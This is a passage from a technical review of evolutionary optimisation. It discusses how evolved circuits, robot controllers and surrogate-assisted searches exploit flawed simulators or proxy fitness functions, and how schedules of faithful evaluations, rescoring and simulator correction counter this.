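Without mutation, an exploit that disappears in a faithful phase stays away. Now suppose that a fraction u of the honest solutions' offspring turn into exploits each generation. A proxy generation then changes the odds from r to

(a × r + u) / (1 − u),

and a faithful generation does the same with b in place of a. With u at 1%, even an endless faithful phase leaves exploits at about 2% of the population, because mutation makes new ones as fast as selection removes them. The cycle of four proxy and two faithful generations, which would otherwise halve the odds each time, settles into a steady swing. Exploits make up about 6% of the population after each faithful phase and 16% after each proxy phase. Longer proxy phases are riskier. Fifteen proxy generations in a row would take the exploits from 2% to more than half.

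Repeated switching may also change how easily mutation produces each type. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* compares digital organisms that evolved in static environments with others that evolved in regularly cycling ones. Those from cycling environments had reserves of pseudogenes, remnants of code that no longer does its former job, which changed what nearby mutations could produce. The paper's interpretation is that these reserves are an adaptation to the switching itself. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* reports related experiments in which, under some patterns of change, the mutation rate also evolved in ways that helped further adaptation.

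Neither study involved a flawed score. But if the same thing happens in an alternating schedule, the second premise would be more likely to hold and the fourth less likely, because the population would stay within a few mutations of both honest and exploiting behaviour. After many cycles, it might adopt honest behaviour quickly in each faithful phase and return to its exploits just as quickly in each proxy phase. A designer who measured f only at the end of the faithful phases would see steady success. Measuring f at the end of the proxy phases as well would show that the exploits keep returning.

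Populations can also lose what they gained in a faithful phase. In a survey of evolved hardware, Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and Thomson tried to evolve circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers. When they scored circuits on a fixed part of the full table of inputs and outputs, no evolved circuit was correct for the whole table. Miller and Thomson then drew a new random set of cases for every generation, so that no circuit could succeed for long by fitting a few of them, but they still obtained no general circuit.

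Gordon and Bentley suggest that evolution retained little from earlier tests in this problem. Each generation's test selected circuits that did well on its own cases, and the next test did not preserve the gain. This is overfitting rather than exploitation in the strict sense, but it undermines the idea that rotating through partial tests must be equivalent to using a complete one. Gordon and Bentley had more success with circuits for square roots, where the missing cases tested only the least significant digits and so mattered less to the score.

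### Old scores after a switch

If a program carries its best candidate over unchanged, as Thompson's did, but does not rescore it when the objective switches, a single exploit can stay in first place through the faithful phase. Suppose the best candidate at the end of a proxy phase is an exploit with a proxy score p of 0.95 and a faithful score f of 0.10, and the best honest solution has an f of 0.70. The program would compare the exploit's old 0.95 with the honest solution's 0.70 and keep the exploit.

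The exploit then stays in the population for the whole faithful phase. The program copies it forward each time and produces more offspring from it than from any honest solution. Those offspring receive new scores of about 0.10 and soon die out, so the population as a whole looks healthy. But the original can multiply again in the next proxy phase, and if the program returns the candidate with the highest recorded score, it returns the exploit. In the two-type model, the number of exploits can therefore never fall below one, however small b is.

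Switching from a faithful phase to a proxy phase can also go wrong. If proxy scores run higher than faithful ones, an honest solution that keeps its old f ranks lower than it would with a fresh p, and the population may lose it needlessly. Each refit of a surrogate creates a similar problem, because scores from the old and new surrogates are not comparable.

Rescoring the survivors at each switch avoids these errors. This takes only one extra evaluation for an algorithm that carries over one candidate, and more for one that keeps half of its population. Without rescoring, though, a faithful phase would rank candidates by a mixture of old and new scores and so wouldn't be faithful. A program that caches scores should also record which objective produced each one.

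### Thompson's circuit on unfamiliar silicon

Thompson moved an evolved population to a different test and measured what happened. He had evolved circuits directly on a ten-by-ten-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be connected in many ways by software. The circuits had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, one circuit's output looked perfect. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed those cells at a constant value. Apparently they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

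Whether this circuit is an exploit depends on the aim. It is an excellent solution if it only has to work in that one corner of that one chip, but if the aim is a design that works on any chip of the same type, the score in that corner is a proxy, and the circuit exploits it by relying on the corner's peculiarities. Lehman and colleagues include a similar case from Babak Hodjat, whose system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. He suspected a bug, but when he tested the solution on every possible input, it was always correct. It relied on the order in which the software happened to evaluate the rules.

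Thompson loaded his final population into a different region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness. Another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations evolution restored perfect performance. At five seconds per evaluation, those 100 generations took about seven hours, or 2% of the original run. When he moved the new population back to the first region, its best circuit lost fitness again, but another circuit worked perfectly.

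This result is more encouraging than we would expect from the two-type model. A 7% loss was enough to rank the old winner below its replacement, so the first premise held. Thompson also reports that the population had converged genetically before its fitness began to rise, yet it still contained a circuit that was nearly perfect in a place where no circuit had ever been tested. Convergence had therefore not removed the variation that the second premise requires. The third premise also held, since 100 generations were enough.

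The return to the first region is harder to interpret. The circuit that worked perfectly there may have been a general design, or it may have depended on the first region and survived 100 generations of selection in the second. Thompson does not report how it scored in both regions. The leading circuit, however, had come to depend on the second region instead of the first. The second region was no broader a test than the first, and a faithful objective needs a broader test to reward circuits that work everywhere.

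The same circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model, and the loss from changing chips can be greater. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and loaded the best circuit onto three others of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

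Whitley and colleagues did not try the rest of the population on the other chips or continue evolution there, so their result bears only on the first premise. Most random circuits on their chip scored exactly zero, and they had to search for one that didn't before evolution could begin. A faithful phase on a new chip would need the same kind of search if the whole population gave no output there.

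As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips can run in parallel, so the broader test need not take longer. He later tried this with five chips at the limits of their operating conditions, starting from the final population of the first experiment. In effect, the circuits evolved for 5,000 generations on a narrow test and then for a further phase on a broad one. This produced somewhat robust circuits in four of five cases.

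In another experiment that Gordon and Bentley describe, Thompson and Paul Layzell again scored circuits across a range of conditions, and also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The evolved circuit used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in hardware as in a digital simulator, which doesn't model the physical quirks of a particular chip.

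## Evidence from robots evolved in simulation and corrected in reality

Thompson moved his circuits between two tests that were equally slow and equally narrow. Robotics tests a schedule more directly, because the simulator is a fast proxy and the physical robot is the slow, faithful objective. Roboticists call the loss of performance between the two the reality gap. Ordinary modelling error can cause it, but Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) point out in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that nothing stops an optimiser from exploiting badly modelled physics either. Engineers usually know where their simulators are weak and avoid those areas. Most robot studies report only how far the score fell on the real machine, which does not separate exploits from error.

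### Finishing on the robot

Early designs used simulation first and real robots second. In 1994, Stefano Nolfi and colleagues ran about 30,000 evaluations in simulation and then about 3,000 on the robot, so the faithful evaluations were about 9% of the total. Jordan Pollack and colleagues also moved only the last generations to real robots, where they used embodied evolution. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) defines this as evolution in a population of physical robots that reproduce with one another while situated in their task environment. Because many robots run at once, the real phase takes less time than it would on one.

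The usual argument for finishing evolution on the real robot comes from Miglino, Lund and Nolfi. They claim that if performance drops on transfer, a few more generations in the real environment will give successful and robust results, as quoted by Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*.

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, measured performance at each step of such a schedule. Her robot, a wheeled Khepera 55 mm across, stayed in one place and had to keep facing a light while continually turning. A random turn changed its heading every fifth time step. A small neural network with 20 adjustable parameters controlled the robot. Meeden evolved controllers in simulation, tested the best one both in simulation and on the robot, and then continued evolution on the robot, starting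 from altered copies of that controller. She repeated this ten times for each of two models of sensor noise.

Scores fell sharply when controllers evolved in simulation were moved to the robot. Further evolution on the robot raised the scores again, though not quite to the level reached in simulation. This supports the claim that a few generations on a real robot restore most of the performance, at least for a simple task. However, every run on the robot started from a controller that had won in simulation, so the experiment does not show what the same number of generations on the robot would have achieved from random controllers.

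The comparison of noise models is more informative about schedules. The standard simulator gave each sensor its own random error. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart and found that their readings often rose and fell together, with a correlation of 85% when a bulb was two feet away and 5% when it was one foot away. Her new model therefore added a shared error. With total noise set at 5%, controllers from the two simulators scored almost the same in simulation and then went through the same evolution on the robot. Those from the more realistic simulator finished with an average of 0.795, against 0.763 for the others, a statistically significant difference, so evolution on the robot had not erased the effect of the earlier simulator.

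Meeden measured transfer error and did not check whether any controller exploited the simulator. One possible exploit is averaging sensor readings. Averaging three sensors cuts the variance of the error to a third if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. A controller that relied on averaging would do better in the standard simulator than on the robot.

Sometimes controllers evolved in simulation need little correction in reality. Duarte and colleagues evolved controllers for the e-puck, another small wheeled robot, to find the right exit from a maze with two junctions in a row. Flashing lights at the start showed which way to turn at each junction. Their simulator used readings recorded from the sensors of two real robots, with added noise. They tested the five best controllers on a real e-puck, 16 times each, without further evolution. The average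 success rate was 79% in simulation and 81% on the robot. Only one of the five did clearly worse on the robot. Its success rate fell from 79% to 56% according to the results table, but the paper's text gives 11 successes out of 16, which would be 69%.

### When the best simulated gait is far from the best real one

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux objected that a few generations on the real robot help only if the best solutions in simulation lie near the best ones in reality. They then examined a case where the two are often not close, using a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor's angle followed a sine wave, and only two numbers could vary, the size of the swing and a constant offset in the position of the legs. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

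The winning controllers from ten runs of evolution covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation. On the real robot, they averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. This wide spread suggests that some of the ten walked fairly well and others hardly moved forward.

Because only two numbers varied, Mouret and colleagues could map the whole search space. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation, and interpolated within each set. At ten seconds each, the robot trials added up to more than 15 hours of walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one was noisier and seemed to have only one important peak. The two maps' high-scoring areas overlapped in one small zone, on one of the simulated peaks. In one corner of the map, gaits scored high in simulation and very badly in reality.

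The gaits in that corner fit the definition of exploits. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the simulator's contact model, which could not accurately reproduce slipping feet, and to unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. This is unusually good evidence of exploitation because the maps show both scores across the whole space and the flaw has a plausible physical cause.

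The maps also show how a late correction can fail. The neighbours of a controller in the bad corner mostly walk badly too, so small changes bring little real improvement for selection to build on. The gaits that transfer to reality are in a different part of the map. In the overlapping zone, though, many controllers covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and their movements looked similar in both. A search could therefore find good gaits using this simulator if it stayed where the simulator was accurate.

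### Learning where the simulator is accurate

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach scores each controller on how far it travels in simulation and, separately, on an estimate of how well the simulator predicts its real behaviour.

To measure the second for a single controller x, Mouret and colleagues run it in both settings and compare the paths taken by the robot's centre. The disparity between simulation and reality is

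D(x) = Σ |r_sim(t) − r_real(t)|²,

where r_sim(t) and r_real(t) are the positions of the centre at time t and the sum runs over the recorded points. A disparity of zero means that the simulator predicted the path exactly. They also tried comparing only the distances covered, which could miss a robot that travels equally far in a different direction. Both measures marked the bad corner as unreliable.

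Running every controller on the robot would defeat the purpose, so the algorithm estimates D from a few trials. It describes each controller by three results from the simulation: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the robot's final heading. It then averages the disparities of the controllers already tested on the robot, giving more weight to those with similar descriptions. This method is called inverse distance weighting. In a common version, the weight is one divided by the square of the distance between descriptions. If a new gait lies at distance 1 from a tested gait with a disparity of 0.1, and at distance 3 from one with a disparity of 0.9, its estimated disparity is

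(1 × 0.1 + 1/9 × 0.9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.18.

The surrogate estimates the simulator's error, whereas most surrogates estimate real fitness. Mouret and colleagues argue that the error is easier to learn. Predicting from a handful of trials how far a legged robot will walk amounts to learning the physics of its body, much of which is already in the simulator. Recognising an unreliable simulation may need only a simple rule. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on the height of the robot's centre would detect this.

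In outline, with d(x) as the estimated disparity, the search runs as follows.

```
tests = a few controllers, run in simulation and on the robot
pop = 40 random controllers
repeat for 200 generations:
    score every x in pop by simulated distance and by d(x)
    pop = breed(pop), favouring any x that no other beats on both scores
    every 20 generations:
        run the most unusual x in pop on the robot
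        add its disparity to tests and update d
return the x with the greatest simulated distance
    among those with d(x) below a chosen limit
```

Selection on two scores prevents exploits from displacing solutions that don't exploit the simulator at any point in the run, so the method doesn't need to recover those solutions after a switch. Suppose that gait A covers 1,400 mm in simulation with an estimated disparity of 0.9, gait B covers 1,000 mm with 0.1, and gait C covers 900 mm with 0.5. B beats C on both scores, so C tends to die out. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so both can stay in the population. A is the exploit, but it can't displace B however far it travels in simulation, and the limit on disparity excludes it at the end.

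It also needs very few real trials. A population of 40 over 200 generations uses 8,000 simulated evaluations and about ten on the robot, so about 0.1% of evaluations are faithful, compared with 9% for Nolfi and colleagues. The robot trials affect selection only through the estimated disparity, so no controller is selected directly on its real distance.

Mouret and colleagues spread the robot trials through the search, although they considered the simpler option of running them all beforehand. They did this because the population moves towards high-scoring gaits, so later trials improve the estimate for those gaits.

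### Ten robot trials, used late or throughout

Mouret and colleagues compared this method with four alternatives on the four-legged robot, with at least ten runs of each.

| Method | Use of the robot in each run | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Final test only | Far below the simulated distance |
| Simulation, then local search | Ten steps of adjustment to the simulated winner | Significantly better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
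| Surrogate of real distance | About ten trials | Better than simulation only, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot |
| Evolution on the robot | 20 trials (four candidates for five generations) | Well below the transferability approach |
| Transferability approach | About ten trials | The best of the five, and close to the simulated distance |

The advantage of the transferability approach was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.006). It gave up some speed for gaits that the simulator predicted well, and it did not find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1,500 mm in either setting. Mouret and colleagues report similar results from a second experiment, in which a robot had to turn the correct way in a T-shaped maze.

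The comparison between late local search and the transferability approach is the closest this literature comes to testing late correction against correction during a run. With about ten runs per method, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison, and they used only one robot with two adjustable numbers.

Besides timing, the two methods differ in how they used their trials. Local search used them to adjust one controller, the one that scored best in simulation. If that controller was in the bad corner, ten small steps were unlikely to reach the real peak. The transferability approach used its trials to judge which regions of the simulation to trust, and chose among many different gaits. A fairer baseline would have kept the best gait from each of the four simulated peaks and tried all four on the robot. That takes only four trials, all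 after the search, and on this map it might well have found the good region.

The version with every robot trial made in advance would have been an even better control, because it would have differed only in timing. Mouret and colleagues describe that version but did not include it in the comparison. Their result is therefore good evidence that a few real trials are better used to find where a proxy fails than to refine the solution that scores best on it. It remains unclear how much of the benefit came from making those trials during the run.

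The surrogate of real distance also used real trials during the search, yet it did not significantly beat evolution on the robot, so alternating between a proxy and real trials was evidently not enough. The proxy also had to be accurate in a useful region of the search space, and ten trials were apparently too few to build such a proxy from scratch.

### Keeping exploits out of the simulation

Another approach makes exploits useless before any robot trial. Nick Jakobi proposed minimal simulations, which accurately model only the features of the world that the intended behaviour needs. Meeden explains that the designer fills in everything else arbitrarily and makes it so unreliable that no successful controller could depend on it.

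Suppose one gait exploits the simulator, scoring 1.0 when the simulated floor has a particular level of grip and 0.1 otherwise, while another scores 0.5 at any level. If the grip is fixed at that particular level, the exploit scores higher. If the simulator varies the grip and reaches that level in a fifth of trials, the exploit averages only 0.28 and the other gait scores higher. This works only if the simulator varies the feature that the exploit depends on. Adding noise to the motors instead would leave the exploit's advantage largely intact.

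Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot, but object that he gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much. Finding out takes many experiments, and for walking robots it is hard to know where to begin. Another drawback, according to Meeden, is that evolution can no longer discover a useful feature of the real world that the designer had not considered relevant. Her results suggest that the form of the noise matters as well as the amount. On the robot, controllers evolved with 5% noise that was partly shared between sensors did better (0.795) than those evolved with 10% independent noise (0.757).

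Designers can also restrict what a controller can do. In a second set of runs in the maze, Duarte and colleagues let the network choose only between following a wall, turning left and turning right. They had written these behaviours by hand to work about equally well in simulation and on the robot. The five best controllers solved 98% of trials in simulation and 95% on the robot. The restriction also ruled out some legitimate solutions. Networks that controlled the wheels directly could cut corners and keep moving while they turned, and sometimes finished faster.

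Slow movement has a similar effect. *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* (Lipson, Bongard and colleagues, 2006) describes machines evolved in simulation to move so slowly that momentum hardly mattered. The 3D-printed machines moved much as the simulator had predicted. Lipson and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an equally predictive simulator for fast, dynamic movement, because small differences in the starting conditions change the outcome too much.

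### Using real trials to repair the simulator

When the simulator can't be made accurate in advance, robot trials can supply the data to correct it. Lipson and colleagues had already evolved gaits directly on a nine-legged machine with compressed-air actuators, using a camera to track a red ball on one of its feet. Evolution found workable gaits, but each evaluation was slow and wore out the machine. They therefore recommend a loop called the estimation-exploration algorithm, which evolves both the controllers and the simulator:

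1. Evolve controllers in the current simulator.
2. Run the best one once on the target robot and record the sensor data.
3. Stop if the robot behaves as predicted.
4. Otherwise, evolve a new set of simulators, whose fitness is how closely they reproduce the recorded behaviour when they run the same controller.
5. Return to step 1 with the best simulator.

Testing an exploit on the real robot helps correct the simulator. For example, a gait might stay balanced only because the simulator makes one leg too light. The real robot falls, and the simulator with the light leg cannot reproduce the fall, so the algorithm replaces it with one that has a heavier leg. The next round of controllers then evolves without that flaw. The algorithm tests the controller with the highest simulated score, which is the one most likely to be an exploit. The transferability approach instead tests the most unusual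 controller in the population, which provides more information about the whole space of controllers but may take longer to reach the current leading exploit.

Lipson and colleagues describe a test in which the simulator began with wrong values for the masses of nine body parts and the delays of eight sensors. In 50 runs of 20 rounds each, the algorithm estimated the delays accurately after a few trials on the target. It estimated the masses less well because the sensors gave only indirect information about them. With controllers evolved in the original simulator, the target moved about at random and made no real progress. After the corrections, controllers transferred smoothly even though the mass estimates were only approximate.

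In *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, Bongard and Lipson (2004) apply the loop to robots that suffer unexpected damage. The algorithm first evolves a simulator that accounts for the damage and then evolves a controller to compensate for it. According to Lipson and colleagues, four or five trials on the target were usually enough to identify a lost leg, motor or sensor and recover most of the original function.

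Both papers put "physical" in quotation marks when they describe the target in the damage tests, apparently because it was a second simulation with known changes. If so, the algorithm only had to find differences that its own simulator could represent. A real robot can differ in ways that no setting of the simulator reproduces. Mouret and colleagues raise this objection to simulator repair in general, arguing that an algorithm that adjusts a simulator of rigid bodies is unlikely to discover a good model of fluid dynamics. Lipson and colleagues reply in effect that it doesn't have to, since their evolved simulators were imperfect and captured only what mattered for the task. Which view is right probably depends on whether the search, after one exploit is removed, can find another in the physics that the simulator still omits.

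Zagal Montealegre and Ruiz del Solar (2007), in *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics*, present Back to Reality, a method that adapts the simulator using only the difference between a behaviour's fitness in reality and in simulation. They used it to develop walking and ball-kicking on Sony's four-legged AIBO robots and report that both behaviours transferred successfully throughout the process. A difference in fitness is much easier to collect than a full record of the sensors, but it carries less information about what is wrong with the simulator. A simulated floor with too much grip and simulated motors with too much power could both make a gait cover 20 cm more than it should. The algorithm would need trials of several gaits to distinguish these two errors.

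*Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster* describes a similar loop for the Nao robot. The researchers started from a stable, hand-written walk. In each round, they optimised it in simulation, tried the result on the robot, and used machine learning to bring the simulator closer to the measurements. Four rounds increased the robot's walking speed by more than 25%. This is direct evidence that repeated alternation can improve performance on a physical robot. But the researchers also chose by hand which features of the walk to optimise in each round, so part of the gain may reflect their judgement about where the simulator could be trusted.

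These methods all assume that the robot's body stays the same. If evolution changes the body too, each real trial requires a new machine. Lipson and colleagues could print the bodies of their robots, but people still had to insert the wiring, batteries and motors. The gap between simulation and reality may also differ from one body to the next, so a correction learned on one robot may not apply to another.

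### A second simulator as the check

A second simulator can stand in for the physical robot as the faithful objective. Eaton, in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved kicks for the Nao in one simulator, V-REP, and tested the winners in another, Webots, before risking the robot. Eaton reasoned that two simulators are unlikely to have the same weaknesses. V-REP, for instance, misplaced the centre of mass of some of the robot's parts. Fitness rewarded how far the ball travelled and how long the robot stayed upright. Each run had 120 candidates and 500 generations, or 60,000 evaluations, and took about a day.

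He checked this by trying ten successful kicks from one run both in Webots and on the robot. Five were stable in Webots, and four of those were also stable on the robot. Three were sometimes unstable in Webots. On the robot, two of these made it fall, and the third kicked well but wobbled badly at the end. The last two were consistently unstable in both.

Four of the ten kicks were stable on the robot. The filter passed five kicks, including all four stable ones. The sample is very small, and some of the kicks were probably closely related because all ten came from the same run. Eaton also ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated ones to avoid damage, and found that slower kicks transferred better, so the real test was somewhat easier than one at full speed would have been.

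Evolution used only V-REP, so the filter is just a final check. Eaton mentions earlier work by Boeing and Bräunl that instead scored every candidate on several physics engines during the search and combined the results.

A second simulator also can't remove an exploit that depends on an error common to both. One of Eaton's kicks worked in both simulators but became slightly unstable as the real robot steadied itself afterwards. He suspected that both simulators had the wrong floor friction. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) proposes extending the idea to a series of increasingly realistic simulators, with physical reality as the last stage. Robots would move up through the series, and data would flow back down to improve each transfer. Each simulator could remove exploits that depend on the cruder physics of the one before it.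 An error shared by every simulator would still reach the robot, and correcting it would again depend on the few trials on the real robot.

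## How many switches, and when to make them

Nolfi and colleagues switched from simulation to the robot once, near the end of the run. Mouret and colleagues ran a robot trial every 20 generations, regardless of how well the simulator was predicting. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002), in *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, called the general problem of choosing which candidates or generations receive a faithful score "evolution control". Their proxy was a neural network surrogate. They studied whether the search converged to the right place and did not look for exploits, but a search that settles on a surrogate's mistake needs the same kind of correction as one that finds an exploit.

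### A surrogate with a false optimum

*Approximate fitness functions*, a patent application by Jin and Sendhoff (2002), describes the experiments in detail. They used two common test functions for optimisers, Ackley and Rosenbrock, as the faithful objectives, and a lower value is better on both. The Ackley function has many shallow dips around one deep minimum. The Rosenbrock function has a curved valley that a search enters easily, but whose lowest point is hard to find. Both functions take almost no time to compute, so the researchers could check any answer.

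A network was trained on 600 points that one evolutionary run on the two-variable Ackley function had visited, to imitate an engineer whose only data come from an earlier project. The points covered the space unevenly, and the network had a false minimum near (1, −4), where the true value is about 8.8. The real minimum is 0, at (0, 0). When evolution used the network as its only fitness function, it converged to the false minimum. A second network, trained on 150 points from a run on the Rosenbrock function, had its lowest point where the true value is very large.

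The Rosenbrock case fits the definition of an exploit, but the cause was a shortage of data. When Jin and Sendhoff added 150 random points to each training set, the false minima disappeared. They also tried this with 12 variables, adding 450 random points to the existing 1,000. The networks fitted their training data well, but the search still converged to the wrong place on both functions.

Random points cover a space much less densely when it has more dimensions. If arranged as a grid, 150 points in two dimensions would give about 12 values for each variable, while 450 points in 12 dimensions would give fewer than two. Matching the two-dimensional coverage in 12 dimensions would take about nine trillion points.

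### How many of twelve candidates need a faithful score

Jin and Sendhoff kept using the faithful objective during the search. In each generation, three parents produced 12 offspring, and the best three offspring became the next parents. The researchers scored some of the 12 with the faithful objective and the rest with the proxy network. They tried every number of faithful scores from 1 to 11 and averaged ten runs for each. In the "random strategy", they chose the candidates for faithful scoring at random. In the "best strategy", they chose those with the best scores from the network. They also tried refitting the network during the run with the new faithful scores.

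| Which candidates got a faithful score | Number needed out of 12, Ackley function | Number needed out of 12, Rosenbrock function |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 9 | Not given |
| The network's best, without refitting | 5 for an accurate reported score, 8 for a near-optimal solution | 6 |
| The network's best, with refitting | 2 for an accurate reported score, about 6 for a near-optimal solution | 5 |

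The patent application does not name the strategy behind every figure. The last two rows almost certainly belong to the best strategy, because the random strategy failed on the Ackley function with fewer than nine. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, a set of tutorial slides by Jin and Rasheed (2005), summarises the best strategy as needing faithful scores for about half of the candidates.

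The figure of nine for random choice matches the earlier calculation for a split generation, in which an exploit spreads if m × (1 − q) is greater than one. Each parent here has four offspring on average, so m is 4 for an exploit that always becomes a parent when the network scores it. The exploit stops spreading when q reaches three quarters, or nine of the 12 candidates. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that every offspring of an exploit is also an exploit. The best strategy does better because a candidate that the network badly overrates is usually near the top of the network's ranking, where it is sure to get a faithful score.

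In the Ackley results with refitting, two faithful scores per generation were enough to make the reported best score accurate, but finding a good solution took about six. A search can therefore need fewer faithful scores to avoid reporting a false success than to find a good solution.

For schedules that alternate whole generations, Jin and Sendhoff advise making more than half of the generations faithful if the surrogate has a false global optimum. Jin and colleagues studied control by generations and by candidates, but the patent application gives counts only for candidates. In the two-type model of exploits and honest solutions, a threshold of one half means that one faithful generation undoes the effect of only one proxy generation. A schedule that follows this advice saves less than half of the faithful evaluations unless it also needs fewer generations.

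Correct convergence also doesn't guarantee a faster search. In *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005) gave four methods and a plain evolutionary algorithm the same budget of 1,200 faithful evaluations on functions of ten variables, with 20 runs each. The method called the "best strategy", with six of 12 candidates scored faithfully, did not significantly improve on the plain algorithm on the sphere function, a smooth bowl that is about the easiest test there is. The other three methods did improve on the plain algorithm there.

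Two of those methods first sorted the offspring into six clusters of similar candidates and gave one candidate from each cluster a faithful score. This spreads the faithful scores over different kinds of candidate, whereas the best strategy can use all six on near-copies of one exploit. The third method was a form of screening, which Gräning and colleagues judged the most stable of the four. On the Ackley function, it beat the plain algorithm in almost all of the 20 runs, while the other methods' results varied widely.

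### Setting the share from the surrogate's recent error

A surrogate's accuracy changes as the population moves and as new data arrive, so a fixed share of faithful generations will be too large at some times and too small at others. Jin and Sendhoff propose adjusting it during the run. They divide the run into cycles of L generations, of which n are faithful. At the end of each cycle, the program compares the faithful score of every candidate in those n generations with the surrogate's prediction and combines the squared differences into a single error E. It then refits the surrogate and sets the number of faithful generations in the next cycle:

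n(next) = n_min + ⌊(E / E_max) × (n_max − n_min)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and E_max is the largest error the designer will accept. The minimum is usually 1, so that every cycle gives some information about the surrogate's accuracy. The rounding presumably applies to the whole product. In the patent application it appears to apply only to E / E_max, but that would keep n at its minimum for every error below E_max.

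Suppose a cycle has six generations of 12 candidates, n can range from 1 to 5, and E_max is 0.2. The current cycle has two faithful generations, which give 24 pairs of scores, and the error is 0.16. The formula gives 1 + ⌊0.8 × 4⌋ = 4, so four of the next six generations are faithful and give 48 pairs. If refitting has reduced the error to 0.06 by the end of that cycle, the following cycle has 1 + ⌊0.3 × 4⌋ = 2 faithful generations. An error of 0.3 would give seven, which is more than the six generations in a cycle, so the program also has to cap n at its maximum.

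The rule always acts on the error from the previous cycle, so Jin and Sendhoff advise against long cycles. The rule also relies on most mutations being small, which keeps the next generation close to the current one, so the surrogate's error will probably be similar.

They tested the rule on the cross-section of a turbine blade, aiming to reduce the pressure loss across the blade while keeping the air leaving it at a set angle. The faithful objective was an airflow simulation, which usually takes hours of computing time per design. The proxy was a pair of neural networks that predicted the pressure loss and the angle. The run lasted 185 generations and used 874 simulations, enough for about 73 fully faithful generations, so the faithful fraction was about 39%, less than the recommended half.

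The run with the surrogates ended with a pressure loss of 0.110, compared with 0.113 for a run of 73 generations on the airflow simulation alone, and the angles were almost identical. Because the run with the surrogates had converged after about 120 generations, Jin and Sendhoff estimate that it saved more than 30% of the computing time. They describe only one run of each kind, both starting from an existing blade. A search that starts near a good design is less likely to meet a false optimum than one that starts at random, so the result is stronger evidence that the rule saves time than that it can correct a search that has gone badly wrong.

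### An exploit that has not appeared yet

The error E covers only the candidates that received faithful scores. If none of those candidates exploits the surrogate and the surrogate predicts their scores well, E is small and the rule cuts the number of faithful generations to its minimum, even if a serious exploit is one mutation away.

Suppose a population of 100 has cycles of ten generations, and a low error has reduced n to 1, so each cycle has one faithful generation and nine proxy generations. A single copy of an exploit then appears just after the faithful generation. If it outranks every honest solution, Thompson's rank-based selection cuts the honest share from 99% to about 0.6%, less than one candidate, over the nine proxy generations. The next faithful generation will reveal a very large error and the rule will increase n, but there may be no honest solutions left to select. With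 the weaker selection of the two-type model, exploits would make up only about 5% of the population by then, and the rule would increase n in time.

Averaging can also hide an exploit that is already present. One candidate in 100 with an error of 0.9 adds as much to the mean squared error as an error of 0.09 in every candidate, which might be harmless. E also counts overrating and underrating equally, although only overrated candidates can be exploits.

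Jin and Sendhoff's method of refitting the surrogate may make this worse. It gives more weight to points the search is likely to visit next and discards points whose weight is below a threshold, to make good use of limited training time. The surrogate becomes more accurate near the current population but may become less accurate elsewhere, where an undiscovered exploit would be.

A simple safeguard would be to rescore the proxy's top-ranked candidate with the faithful objective every generation. In a population of 100, this adds one faithful evaluation per generation, and it would expose an exploit in the generation when the exploit first ranked top. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* describes schedules that rescore the best candidate, but as an alternative to faithful generations, not as a trigger for them.

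### Comparing ranks

Measuring the proxy's error in points can also be too strict. A proxy that gives every candidate ten extra points is harmless, but its error would keep n at the maximum for the whole run. In *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance*, Ulmer, Streichert and Zell instead measure whether the surrogate selects the right candidates.

Their algorithm uses screening, with five parents and 35 faithful scores in each generation. The 35 tested candidates have both surrogate and faithful scores, so the program can check which five would have become parents based on the surrogate scores. Each of those five that is also among the five best by faithful score adds points, 34 for the best, 33 for the second best, and so on down to 30 for the fifth. A perfect surrogate gets 160 points, and random choice gets about 23 on average.

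The program produces more offspring for the surrogate to screen in the next generation if the surrogate does better than random choice, and fewer if it does worse. Suppose the surrogate's five include the candidates that are truly first, second and fourth. It scores 34 + 33 + 31 = 98 points, which is 55% of the way from random to perfect, so the number of offspring rises by 55% of the maximum step. Ulmer and colleagues print a formula for increases that has the opposite effect, giving a perfect surrogate no increase. That contradicts their own explanation, and a similar formula in the slides by Jin and Rasheed works as described here.

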